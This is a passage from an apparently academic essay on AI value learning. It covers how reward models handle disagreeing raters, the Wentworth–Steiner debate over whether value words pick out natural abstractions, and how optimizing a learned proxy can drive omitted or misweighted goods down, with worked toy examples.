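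Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a single reward model. When the two groups were equal in size, it predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, it predicted 71.6% of the first group's choices but only 42.0% of the second's, which is worse than chance.

Training separate reward models doesn't settle what the language model should do when they conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues trained it to maximize the average reward of whichever group is worst off, a *max-min* objective. Its answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's preferences and 60.0% by the other's. A language model trained on the single reward model from the ten-to-one data beat the original 55.1% of the time by the majority's preferences and 45.1% by the minority's.

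Max-min is a reasonable rule for groups of people who must share a system, but it is less suitable for the senses of a word. If the two reward models measured contentment and achievement, a system that could recommend only one life would choose (0.1,0.1) over (4,0), because its lower score is 0.1 rather than 0. A system that could vary its answers would do better by recommending contented lives (4,0) and accomplished lives (0,4) equally often, which averages 2 in each sense. But if either good is enough to make a life go well, there is no reason to judge a life by its lower score.

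Dividing raters into groups may also be too crude. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses low-rank reward modelling, in which all raters share a few scoring functions and each rater has personal weights for combining them. Adding a new rater takes little extra training because the model has to learn only that person's weights.

### What comparisons can reveal

Methods that cluster or describe raters assume that a sense belongs to a person. But a rater who cares about both helpfulness and safety may judge by one today and by the other tomorrow. Whether a learner can discover the senses depends on what determines which one a rater uses:

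| What determines the sense | Example | Data that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Everyone judges safety when a request looks dangerous | Ordinary comparisons |
| The rater | Some people always judge safety | Several labels from each rater |
| The occasion | The same person judges the same pair by safety one day and helpfulness the next | Several labels from one occasion, or a record of the sense used |

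Anthropic's original labels were mostly of the first kind, so Siththaranjan and colleagues had to relabel half of them to hide the criterion.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives exact results for a single pair of answers. When raters split evenly, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, each rater may be choosing at random, or nobody may have a preference and the form may force them to choose. All three cases produce the same data if the labels are anonymous and allow only two responses.

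Asking the same people twice separates the first case from the others. Saravanan and colleagues define *persistent disagreement*, *τ*, as the variance between raters in their average choice, with one answer counted as +1 and the other as −1. They prove that

*τ*/2 = (chance that two different raters disagree) − (chance that one rater gives two different answers)

If half the raters firmly prefer one answer and half firmly prefer the other, two different raters disagree half the time and nobody changes their mind, so *τ* is 1. If everyone chooses at random, two raters still disagree half the time, but each rater also changes their mind half the time, so *τ* is 0. Allowing raters to abstain reveals the third case. In simulations, the researchers could reliably tell whether to average out the disagreement, personalize the answers or ask further questions only when they had both repeated labels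 and abstentions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a similar argument from Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues that binary comparisons are sometimes not enough to separate groups with different preferences.

A rater who switches between senses at random also has a *τ* of 0. Repeated labels on a single pair can't distinguish this rater from an inattentive one, but averaging the labels would be reasonable only if the rater were inattentive. A high *τ* doesn't prove that raters use different senses either, because two people may both mean "more accurate" by "better" and disagree about the facts.

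Even unlimited comparisons of every pair may not determine which senses raters are using. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers, A, B and C. In one population, half of the people rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. In another, half rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but the compromise answer is A in the first and B in the second. Asking each person for a full ranking would distinguish the two populations.

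### Recording the sense

A more direct approach is to ask about one value at a time. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) start from a list of named values and comparisons of which option better serves each one. They fit a shared Bradley-Terry score for each value, then sort people into groups that weight the values differently. A person's overall score for an option is the weighted sum of its scores on each value. They applied the method to real data on choices between train routes. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to sequences of decisions and note that a person's weights are harder to learn when the values are correlated.

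*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) measures people's values with a questionnaire instead of inferring them from comparisons. For each question, the system uses the person's profile and the question itself to pick the two values that matter most, so one person can judge different questions by different values. Language models matched people's profiles better when given only the selected values than when given the whole profile.

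These methods need someone to list the values in advance. The weighted sum also assumes a rate of exchange between values. With equal weights, it gives the lives at (4,0), (0,4) and (2,2) the same score, as the linear classifier did. The shared scores assume that people agree about what each value means, even if they disagree about its importance. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues provide a way to check this with *coherence*, the share of each person's comparisons on a value that the shared score predicts correctly, averaged over people. Low coherence for "safety" could mean that the raters were careless or the model was poor, but it could also mean that "safety" has several senses.

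## Does a value word point to one real pattern that a learner could find?

Asking raters about one named value at a time works only if someone has drawn up a sensible list of values. Whether there is a right list depends on what value words refer to. If "human values" picks out a real pattern, as "tree" seems to, a learner that studies the world should find that pattern by itself, and a few examples would be enough to attach the word to it. John Wentworth and Charlie Steiner, who both work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), debated this at length online. Wentworth thinks the pattern probably exists, while Steiner thinks people assume it exists because they have a word for it.

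### Trees

Steiner once hoped that an AI could use the phrase "human values" to find the thing it refers to, but came to see this as a mistake. People invent labels to help them get by in a complicated world, and they can do so without first finding anything for the labels to refer to. Steiner concluded that we need a theory of how to do reasonably well without a precise notion of human values.

Wentworth replied with a thought experiment in which a group of people split off from the rest of humanity long ago and developed their own language. If they live among trees, they will surely have a word that matches our "tree". His main evidence is that small children learn such words from a handful of examples. There are about a million ways to sort 20 objects into "tree" and "not tree", and five yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 32 of them. A child who learns the word from five examples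 must therefore have started with few candidate meanings.

But the list could come from the child rather than the trees. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds arrive at the same concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar. All children have human brains, so their minds are similar.

Steiner answered by asking whether an acorn counts as a tree, or a sprouted acorn in a plastic bag, or a big log with its bark stripped off. People in some other culture probably disagree with you about at least two such cases, and you might answer differently yourself in another context.

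Wentworth called these the wrong questions, because a cluster can be precise even if its border isn't. Suppose a set of points follows a normal distribution with mean 3.55 and variance 2.08. It may be unclear whether a point at 7, about 2.4 standard deviations from the mean, belongs to this cluster or a nearby one, but the mean and variance are still exact. Similarly, "tree" refers to a definite statistical pattern in the world, which need not settle whether a log is a tree. Wentworth thinks human values are like this too, so a question about what someone wants need not always have a definite answer.

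Steiner objected that this assumes there is one concept to be precise about. If you call logs trees in one conversation and not in another, you may be using two related concepts, or no stable concept at all. Wentworth replied that the existence of one concept follows from how people use the word to make predictions. If one concept covered saplings and another covered logs, people could not learn about saplings by examining logs, but they can, for example by using the rings in a log to work out how fast a sapling will grow.

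At this point the dispute is about facts. "Jade" would fail Wentworth's test, since a chemist who analyses jadeite learns little about nephrite. For "a life that goes well", the test is whether we can learn anything new about accomplished lives by studying contented ones. Wentworth would have a point if both kinds of life turned out to protect people from the same illnesses for the same reason, and Steiner would have a point if they shared only the label.

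Steiner's other objection was about limited data. A learner has to prefer some patterns to others, usually the simpler ones, and which patterns are simpler depends on the language used to describe them. In our table of lives, "contentment plus achievement is more than 2" is a short rule in a language built around addition, and "contentment is more than 2 or achievement is more than 2" is short in one built around logic. Both rules fit every label, but the life at (2,2) is good only under the addition rule.

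Wentworth accepted that no algorithm will have a perfect model of human values at any given time, but expected a large class of algorithms to converge because they all learn from the same universe. On this view, a learner is aligned if it has the right procedure for updating its model. Steiner replied that we can't tell whether a procedure for learning values performs well without already having some notion of human values to judge it by. Wentworth had meant only that the procedure finds patterns that really exist. They didn't discuss the difference further, but it matters because a procedure could find every real pattern in human behaviour and still give us no way to tell which of them we meant.

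### Summaries that any mind would need

Wentworth bases his side of the argument on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. An abstraction here is a summary that keeps the information useful for prediction and drops the rest. The hypothesis is that some abstractions suit the world so well that many different kinds of minds will end up using them.

The standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving, so detailed knowledge of their motion soon becomes useless. After a short time, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box help anyone predict what the gas will do. This is a fact about the gas, so it would also hold for an alien or a superintelligence.

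Wentworth's definition of a cluster is close to Boyd's, except that it doesn't require a mechanism. The members of a cluster are *conditionally independent* given a summary. For example, examining one tree can teach you about other trees if you know little about them, but if you already knew every general fact about trees, you would learn only about that particular tree. The word "tree" refers to these general facts, which are far too many for any one person to know.

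Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when two minds must share a summary. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them differently. Alice uses a hidden variable, Λ, which is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
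- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent for two distant parts of the gas. You can measure it with a thermometer in either part, and once you know it, knowing the details of one part doesn't help you predict the details of the other.

Suppose that Alice's and Bob's hidden variables both satisfy mediation. By the theorem, Alice can be sure of being able to work out her variable from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If her variable is redundant, *X*₁ and *X*₂ each contain the information in it. Any information they share has to pass through Bob's variable, so his variable contains it too. Conversely, Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his variable, so Alice can be sure only if she can work out her variable from either observation alone. The result also holds approximately when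 the conditions hold approximately.

Wentworth and Lorell say that many sets of observations have no natural latent, not even an approximate one, so the theorem does not guarantee one for every word people use. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into observations.

To apply the theorem to our table of lives, suppose each person keeps a diary for two years, and you can tell from either year's diary whether the life is contented, accomplished or neither. Suppose also that once you know which type of life it is, reading one year's diary gives you no more information about the other year's. The three-way type is then a natural latent, but the label "good" is not, because mediation fails: if you know only that a life is good, reading about a contented first year still gives you reason to expect a contented second year.

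If Bob knows which of the three types a life belongs to, he can work out whether Alice calls it good. But he can just as easily work out whether it is accomplished, or whether it is contented. These are the only three ways to merge three types into two groups, and nothing in the diaries favours the one that matches "good". In this example, the senses of the word are real patterns that any capable learner would find, but the learner can't tell from the same data why the word covers two of them.

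### Two ways to cut an L

Even a word's separate senses may not be there for a learner to find. In a related discussion, one commenter contrasted data drawn from several overlapping normal distributions (Gaussians) with data spread evenly inside rectangles. With enough data, a learner can recover the Gaussians to any desired accuracy, because only one set of Gaussians, in one set of proportions, produces exactly that mixture. Statisticians call such a mixture *identifiable*. The rectangles may be impossible to recover, because two rectangles can form the same L in two different ways.

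Suppose that people's lives are spread evenly over an L. Contentment and achievement can each be anything from 0 to 4, but nobody has more than 2 of both. A learner that looks for two rectangular clusters has two options:

| Cut | Larger cluster (2/3 of lives) | Smaller cluster (1/3 of lives) |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | contentment 0–4, achievement 0–2 | contentment 0–2, achievement 2–4 |
| Vertical | contentment 0–2, achievement 0–4 | contentment 2–4, achievement 0–2 |

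The horizontal cut groups a life at (1,1) with the fairly contented life at (3,1), while the vertical cut groups it with the fairly accomplished life at (1,3). Both cuts predict exactly the same distribution of lives, so no amount of additional data of this kind would help a learner choose between them.

Both cuts also satisfy mediation, since contentment and achievement are independent inside each rectangle. But they fail redundancy, because you can tell which side of the horizontal cut a life is on from its achievement alone, but often not from its contentment, and the reverse is true of the vertical cut. So conditional independence alone does not guarantee a unique answer, which may be why Wentworth and Lorell's theorem needs both conditions.

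Even in the Gaussian case, the answer is unique only if the learner knows in advance that the clusters are Gaussian. Another participant in Wentworth and Steiner's exchange pointed out that real clusters never have exactly the shape a model assumes, and that someone has to choose the features before any clustering can start. Wentworth replied that the aim is to point to the pattern in the world rather than to anyone's approximate model of it. This works for trees, because different approximate models can all be improved by checking them against the same forests. It is less clear that it works when, as with the L, two incompatible models already predict everything equally well.

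Value words probably resemble the L more than they resemble well-separated Gaussians, though the evidence is thin. Liu and colleagues found that two language models largely agreed on which values resemble each other but drew the boundaries between clusters differently, as one would expect if there were several acceptable places to draw them. The two criteria in the COMPAS dispute are even harder to separate, because one program can sometimes satisfy both. Raters who care about different criteria may then call the same programs fair, leaving the learner no separate clusters of cases to find.

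### Concepts and rewards

Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI, gives a different reason to doubt that all minds would converge on the same concepts. Sotala thinks an animal forms concepts around what it finds rewarding. Suppose an action in one situation brings a reward, and four other situations each offer a way to reach that one. The animal benefits from treating the four as alike, however different they look. Similarly, small children find the distinction between adults and children very natural because adults can do much more to help or hinder them.

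Sotala also gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this was an emergency island to escape to, although the navigators sometimes used islands that didn't exist. The navigators had great difficulty understanding maps drawn from above. Both groups were sailing the same ocean, but they had different tools and formed different concepts.

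Wentworth agrees that values affect which concepts a mind uses. An alien that cared about nothing on the Earth's surface would have no concept of a tree. But Wentworth thinks values only select from a set of concepts that the world determines. On this view, the set is also roughly discrete, so there is no continuous range of concepts that are almost but not quite "tree". If this is right, we can define human concepts precisely without first modeling human values in detail.

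Another commenter doubted that the set is discrete. If you compress a picture of a dog into 100 colours, the best palette changes slightly with the dog's angle and the way you measure errors, so perhaps concepts also shift gradually with a mind's values and training. Wentworth answered with a picture of six clusters of points arranged in two rows and three columns. Different algorithms will place the clusters slightly differently, but they will find six groups, two rows or three columns, with no continuous range of groupings in between.

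This reply works for trees, but it is weaker for "good", because a learner needs to know which of several real groupings a value word picks out. A creature that found only finished work rewarding would have good reason to group contented lives without finished work with lives that had neither contentment nor finished work. It would not be mistaken about how people live.

Sotala also gives an example from law. American law once gave landowners control of the space above their land to an indefinite height, but when aeroplanes arrived, it changed so that owners couldn't keep them out. Sotala suggests that people redefined ownership because the old concept got in the way of something else they valued. Wentworth thinks the law had only defined a natural concept badly and then fixed the definition. Sotala's account seems better here, because it is hard to see how a natural concept could settle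 how high a person's land extends, apart from what people want from owning land. Like "my land", "fair" and "harm" may well depend more on what people want than "tree" does.

### Too many patterns

*Take 4*, Steiner's later version of the objection, grants that some abstractions are natural but argues that there may be too many of them. People have several ways of talking about one another, each with its own building blocks, and more than one of the resulting concepts is called "human values". If any of these concepts is natural, it is just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and they may even form a continuum. The structure of the world would still rule out most candidate concepts, but the examples would have to distinguish among the rest, so someone would have to choose them much more carefully.

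*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if more of the learning algorithms that can efficiently learn our universe favour it. The most natural concept here would be a minimal model of what the various models of human values have in common, and AI systems would tend to learn that one. When a commenter asked what this concept could be used for, the answer was that it would be safe to give to an AI as a goal, but the essay does not argue for this and is presented as unconfident. The argument also assumes that the models have something substantial in common. In our table, the contented and accomplished lives have in common only that neither is at (0,0).

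By November 2025 Wentworth had also begun to separate things that people call by the same name. *Human Values ≠ Goodness* defines a person's values, roughly, as whatever makes her feel yearning when she imagines it, and goodness as whatever people tell one another to value, such as sharing toys and obeying teachers. The two overlap, especially for love, but they often conflict, as when gay men have felt attraction to other men in societies that called it wrong. Wentworth adds that we don't know what human values are "or even whether they're A Thing at all".

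Commenters thought this still combined several different things. One commenter values helping sick friends on reflection, but feels annoyance rather than yearning at the prospect of delivering groceries. Another described a twelve-year-old girl who loves a style of dress because older teenagers wear it. Her enthusiasm is real, but it came from other people's messages. Wentworth replied that such a liking is one of her values if the style itself excites her, but not if she only wants people to like her. *Don't use the phrase "human values"*, another essay from that month, lists other meanings of the phrase, including the preferences most people share, the preferences they would have after reflection, and whatever is morally good.

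### Reward as evidence

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* contains Wentworth's most careful statement of what would make values real. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but we can learn and make predictions about him because thousands of pages and several films are consistent with there being one such boy, and they would be much harder to summarize without the idea of him. Wentworth thinks that people learn about their own values from the reward signals in their brains, as readers learn about Harry from the books. A person's values are real to the extent that one consistent valuation can summarize her reward signals. Whether one can is an empirical question, and Wentworth says that the sceptic about values is entirely right if the signals can't be compressed this way.

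One example from a discussion of the essay is rats that dislike very salty water until they are short of salt, and then like it. We could describe them as changing their values or as always valuing a steady level of salt. Wentworth's view implies that the better description is the one that summarizes all the rewards more briefly.

The same test applies to contentment and achievement. If a person always exchanges one for the other at the same rate, a single formula such as *x* + *y* describes what she finds rewarding. If she finds only contentment rewarding on some days and only achievement on others, we need two formulas and a rule for switching between them. A short rule, such as wanting rest after work, would still be evidence of a single underlying value, as the steady level of salt is. If the rule were as long as a record of her moods, she would have two values with the same name.

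Even if each person passed the test, different people might have different values. Wentworth set aside disagreements between people in the exchange with Steiner, but a whole community shares words like "fair".

### Values that merge

A mind may also unify values that were separate before. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to represent its earlier values as "examples or special cases of other simpler and more broadly-scoped values". Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare, which covers many of those intuitions as well as cases they did not settle. Similarly, many Westerners treat loyalty, authority and purity as important only insofar as they prevent harm, and are less likely than other people to condemn strange but harmless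 acts.

Ngo thinks agents balance simplicity against *conservatism*, or keeping the values and goals they already have. Utilitarians accept many conclusions that most people find repugnant, which suggests they give simplicity unusual weight. People seldom feel the need to systematize their taste in food, and Ngo thinks AI systems may systematize their values less than people do.

Systematizing a value can give different results depending on which other values the AI combines it with. In Ngo's examples, an AI that values human morality and coordination with other AIs might merge them into benevolence towards all agents, while an AI that values human morality and obedience might merge them into doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. Two learners could therefore pick up the same senses of "good" from the same examples and later unify them differently.

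Merging can also make a value disappear. Ngo describes an agent that unifies all but one of its values under a single principle. The remaining value then looks disproportionately complicated, so a pressure towards simplicity may remove it. A learner that explained contentment, friendship and health as forms of pleasure might drop achievement in this way. These are conjectures about how training works, and Ngo says that simplicity and conservatism still need technical definitions.

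Unifying several concepts can be a discovery rather than an invention. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how Greek astronomers had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, and later discovered that both were the planet now called Venus. Hedonists believe they have made a similar discovery about well-being. Astronomers could use the orbit of one planet to predict when each "star" would appear. A unified theory of value would need some comparable success, in addition to being simpler than the list of values it replaced.

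### Possible tests

In *The Plan* (2025), his review of that year's research, Wentworth proposes training neural networks of several designs on different sets of images or video to see whether their representations converge. He considers natural latents a starting point rather than a full theory, because they show what information a mind needs but reveal much less about how it will represent that information.

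One commenter predicts that two networks trained on different data would often disagree about how much something like a plastic Christmas tree counts as a tree. Wentworth could accept such disagreement about borderline cases without giving up his view, as he accepts that logs are unclear cases. His view would be in trouble if one network's summary of ordinary trees could not be recovered from the other's.

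Success with physical objects might still not extend to values. A commenter on *The Plan* argues that concepts like love and humour depend on how a particular mind is built, so they may not be natural concepts for an AI with a different design. Comparing existing language models can't settle this, because the agreement Liu and colleagues found between them may come from the human writing they all learned from. A better test would keep the data fixed and vary what the learners are rewarded for. If the learners still grouped people's lives in the same way, that would support Wentworth's view, but if their groupings changed with the rewards, that would support Sotala's. In the second case, a developer could not count on an AI already having the human concept.

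Wentworth also suggested a test for people, in which two people in separate, identical rooms each point to whatever a word names, and we check whether they point to the same thing. He thinks "human values" is too abstract for this, but particular value words are not. One could show people unfamiliar cases of fairness, let them learn the relevant facts, and ask again. If their answers converged as they learned more, this would be evidence that they had all been imperfectly tracking a single pattern. If they settled into stable, opposing groups, as the two sides of the COMPAS dispute seem to have done, this would support Steiner's suggestion that they are using related but distinct concepts.

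Part of Steiner's position would still hold whatever such a result showed. In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, Steiner argues that nobody can infer a person's values without making theoretical choices, such as which atoms count as part of the person and what to do if she says different things at different times. *Goodhart* adds that several accounts of what a person wants may fit the exact state of her brain, and that all of them can be acceptable models of it, so there need not be one correct account. If so, the builder of a value learner has to decide which models to use and what to do when they disagree, even with better data about the brain.

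## What goes wrong when a learned value concept is optimized?

Several accounts of what a person values can fit the same evidence and still disagree about cases nobody has judged. This does little harm while people use the accounts to classify ordinary lives, because the accounts mostly agree about those. It matters much more when someone builds a system to produce whatever scores highest on one of them, since the system may search for lives unlike any in the evidence.

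### Learning the word "happy"

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that which countries rank as happiest depends on how surveys measure happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people say how meaningful their lives are. The word "happy" must still mean something, because everyone can agree that a millionaire with a loving family, who spends his time hiking and surfing, is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

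Alexander imagines a child learning "happy" from such cases. Her parents tell her that the millionaire must be very happy and the prisoner very sad. After enough examples she can use the word, but the examples don't determine whether it refers to how highly people rate their lives or to how much positive emotion they feel, because the millionaire has more of both. Suppose she then hears about a Finn who rates his life highly but feels little positive emotion, and a Costa Rican who feels a lot of it but rates his life lower. She will still have an opinion about which is happier. Alexander suspects that the opinion comes from some random difference in how she started, much as copies of one image classifier gave different answers when D'Amour and colleagues changed only the random seed. Another child might form the opposite opinion, yet the two could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness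 and never notice that their concepts differ.

One of Alexander's readers suggested principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the line along which data vary most. Another replied that the method shows how the measures vary together, but not which matters more to happiness. Someone who thinks only positive emotion matters would have no reason to change her mind after seeing the line.

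### Strong grips and train lines

Alexander took the phrase "tails come apart" from an earlier essay about pairs of traits, such as grip strength and arm strength. People with strong arms usually have strong grips, but the person with the strongest arm often doesn't have the strongest grip. If you plot the two traits against each other, the points form a tilted ellipse, and its highest point is not the one furthest to the right unless the ellipse narrows to a line.

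Suppose grip strength and arm strength are normally distributed in a town of 1,000 people, with a correlation of 0.9. The strongest grip in town will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the person who has it will, on average, have an arm strength 0.9 × 3.2 ≈ 2.9 standard deviations above average. About two people in a thousand have stronger arms than that, so the person with the strongest grip is near the top for arm strength but often not first.

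Moral theories seem to diverge more sharply than grip strength and arm strength do. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But in Alexander's deliberately absurd extremes, the utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer wants everyone to sing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. The person with the strongest grip still has very strong arms, but the believer would find the utilitarian's universe abominable rather than second best.

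Alexander therefore replaces the ellipse with a San Francisco Bay Area train map. The Red Line and the Green Line share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then end on opposite sides of the map. Ordinary moral cases are like the shared track, where it makes no difference which line you are on. Alexander thinks his moral sense favors following both lines, so either destination would feel wrong to him.

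The two pictures differ in where the extreme cases come from. The strongest person in a town is one of its residents, so whatever links grip strength to arm strength in the other residents applies to her too. But people didn't learn right from wrong from examples like universes full of rats, and agreement about theft is no reason to expect agreement about such universes. Alexander adds that the problem arises only for people who, like him, think that morality depends on our conception of it. A realist such as Boyd can say that one line leads to what is really good, but a learner whose examples all come from the shared track still can't tell which line that is.

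### Guzey's objection

Alexander assumes that the ingredients of happiness usually go together. Alexey Guzey, in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, replies that positive emotion and meaning may be negatively correlated, because the most meaningful lives consist of fighting adversity for an important goal. Guzey quotes a chief executive who is passionate about the job but finds its pressure almost unbearable at times, and a veteran who both hated and loved the Vietnam War. Guzey then picks further examples and produces a diagram with no trade-off. Guzey concludes that nobody can survey every way of living, so people will choose the examples that suit their story, and that Alexander's argument is meaningless because an opposite one is just as plausible.

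Guzey is right that Alexander gives no real evidence for a positive correlation. If different countries come first on different measures, the measures could have a weak positive correlation, a negative one or none. But Guzey's evidence is also anecdotal, and soldiers and chief executives are hardly typical, so neither essay shows the sign of the correlation.

The sign of the correlation between contentment and achievement matters less than Guzey thinks, because Alexander's argument requires only that more than one rule fit the familiar cases. In our table of lives, the correlation is −0.5, yet several quite different learners reproduce every label. A positive correlation would explain why people can use different rules without noticing. If the correlation were strongly negative, people who each attended to a different ingredient would constantly argue about happiness, and might well have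 invented two words for it. An optimizer would also be more dangerous to them, because pushing one ingredient to its limit would tend to reduce the other.

### The best life according to each learner

Suppose that contentment and achievement can each rise to 10, and that an optimizer can bring about any life within those limits. The linear, prototype and exemplar learners agree on every label in the original table. The optimizer's choice depends on whose score it maximizes, and on whether that score measures similarity to the good lives alone or compares it with similarity to the lives that are not good:

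| Score to maximize | Best life | Score there |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: *x* + *y* − 2 | (10,10) | 18 |
| Prototype: similarity to the good average | (2,2) | 1.00 |
| Exemplar: summed similarity to good lives | (4,0) or (0,4) | 1.00 |
| Exemplar: share of total similarity | close to (10,0) or (0,10) | 0.98 |

The linear formula always gives a higher score to more of either good, so the optimizer goes to the corner. Maximizing similarity keeps the optimizer near the data. With the prototype learner, it stops at the average good life, and with the exemplar learner, it reproduces lives the rater has already called good.

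In the last row, the exemplar learner gives the life at (10,0) a relative score of 0.98, as high as its score for the contented life at (4,0), even though (10,0) hardly resembles anything the rater called good. Its summed similarity to the good lives is 0.0025, compared with 1.00 at (4,0). The relative score stays high because moving from (4,0) to (10,0) adds 6 to the distance from the contented life and 6 to the distance from the life with neither good. Both similarities shrink by a factor of about 400, so the ratio between them hardly changes. The prototype learner's relative score likewise stays at 0.94 along the diagonal from (2,2) to (10,10).

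A classifier's confidence shows only that one label fits a case better than the other. Both labels may fit very badly, so high confidence does not show that the case resembles the classifier's examples. A developer who sees an optimized life score 0.98 still does not know whether the rater ever judged anything like it.

Small differences between learners can also grow under optimization. The flexible learner from earlier adds a term *cxy* to the linear formula, and the labels don't determine *c*. If *c* is −0.2, the two learners still agree on which lives in the table are good. The life at (2,2) scores 1.2 instead of 2, which still counts as good. But at (10,10) the same term subtracts 20, so the life that the linear learner ranks first scores −2 and is not good. The flexible learner instead ranks (10,0) and (0,10) first, with scores of 8.

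### Dropping, blending and leaving the data

An optimizer can fail people when the learner has dropped a sense of "good". If the learned concept covers only contentment, for example, the optimizer has no reason to produce achievement.

If a learner has blended two senses of a value concept, it may give its highest score to a life that is good in neither sense. This happened when average win rates ranked the life at (0.1, 0.1) first. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model of moral judgments about humanitarian aid, similarly warns that a single reward fitted to judgments from many cultures could produce a rule that none of those cultures holds.

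A learner that has kept both senses can still lead the optimizer outside the region where people applied them. We can't tell from the labels in the table whether the life at (10,10) is good, just as we couldn't for the life at (4,4).

These failures are worth distinguishing because they require different amounts of optimization. Blending the concept's senses can do harm even when a system is only choosing among three or four ordinary options. Only a strong enough optimizer will reach cases outside the training data. Dropping a sense may do no harm for a long time, until the system can increase what the learner measures only by sacrificing what it ignores.

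### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when dropping an attribute must end badly. In their model, a human gives a robot a *proxy*, a score that stands in for what the human actually values. They assume the following:

- A state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible value.
- The human's utility is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute.
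- Resources are limited. A state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where the cost *C* is continuous and also rises strictly with every attribute.
- The proxy is continuous and rises strictly with each attribute that it includes, but it leaves out at least one.
- The robot keeps going until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit if it has none.

Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them a little and spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts.

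This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem adds the condition that, for every level *u*, the states that are both possible and worth at least *u* to the human form a *compact* (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This condition holds if and only if every such proxy is dangerous, in the sense that optimizing it will eventually push the human's utility down to any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

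Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. A system that maximizes revenue plus engagement will at first move resources to where they add more value, and could bring all four to 5, for a total of 20. If it keeps going, revenue and engagement approach 7.07 each while diversity and well-being fall to 0. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found an eventual loss of total value whichever two attributes the system maximized.

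How far the theorem applies to "a life that goes well" depends heavily on its assumptions. In our example, contentment can reach 10 whatever the level of achievement, so an optimizer that ignores achievement gains nothing by destroying it. If either good is enough for a good life, then utility does not rise strictly with both, and (10,0) may be fine. Since neither good can fall below zero, the possible loss is also limited. If a unit of contentment always made up for a lost unit of achievement and took the same resources to produce, trading one for the other would never do harm, but the compactness condition rules this case out. The theorem is therefore most worrying for values that people need at least some of and whose absence can get very bad, such as freedom from pain.

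In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses when it is harmful to maximize everyday proxies, such as test scores for education and step counts for health. One of Neth's criticisms of the theorem is that a proxy can be sensitive to every attribute and still be too simple. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that include everything people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. They looked at the *Pareto frontier*, the states in which you can't increase one attribute without reducing another. They proved that some such proxy will drive human value to or below a given level exactly when some state on the frontier is that bad.

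Suppose that contentment, *x*, and achievement, *y*, are limited so that *x*² + *y*² is at most 100. The proxy 100*x* + *y* rises with both goods, but it is highest at about (10, 0.1), a life with almost no achievement, which would badly disappoint someone who wanted a balanced life. If both goods can instead reach their maximum of 10 together, every proxy that rises with both is highest at (10, 10). Wrong weights do harm only if the goods can't all be maximized together, which is one reason to find out whether Boyd is right that human goods support one another.

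Cross and colleagues also prove that a proxy can be almost perfectly accurate and still catastrophic. They start with the correct value function and add a very thin spike at the worst state, giving that state the maximum score. With further small adjustments, the new function is as close to the correct one as you like over as much of the range as you like, but a strong enough optimizer will still pick the worst state. Cross and colleagues note that this proves such proxies exist but doesn't show how likely training is to produce one, and they describe their construction as not particularly natural.

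### Extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the ways this can happen into four types, two of which correspond to Alexander's two pictures.

*Regressional Goodhart* occurs when a proxy equals the true value plus random noise. Choosing the highest score then partly means choosing lucky noise. If value and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero, a case with proxy score *p* has an expected true value of

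*p* × (variance of value) / (variance of value + variance of noise)

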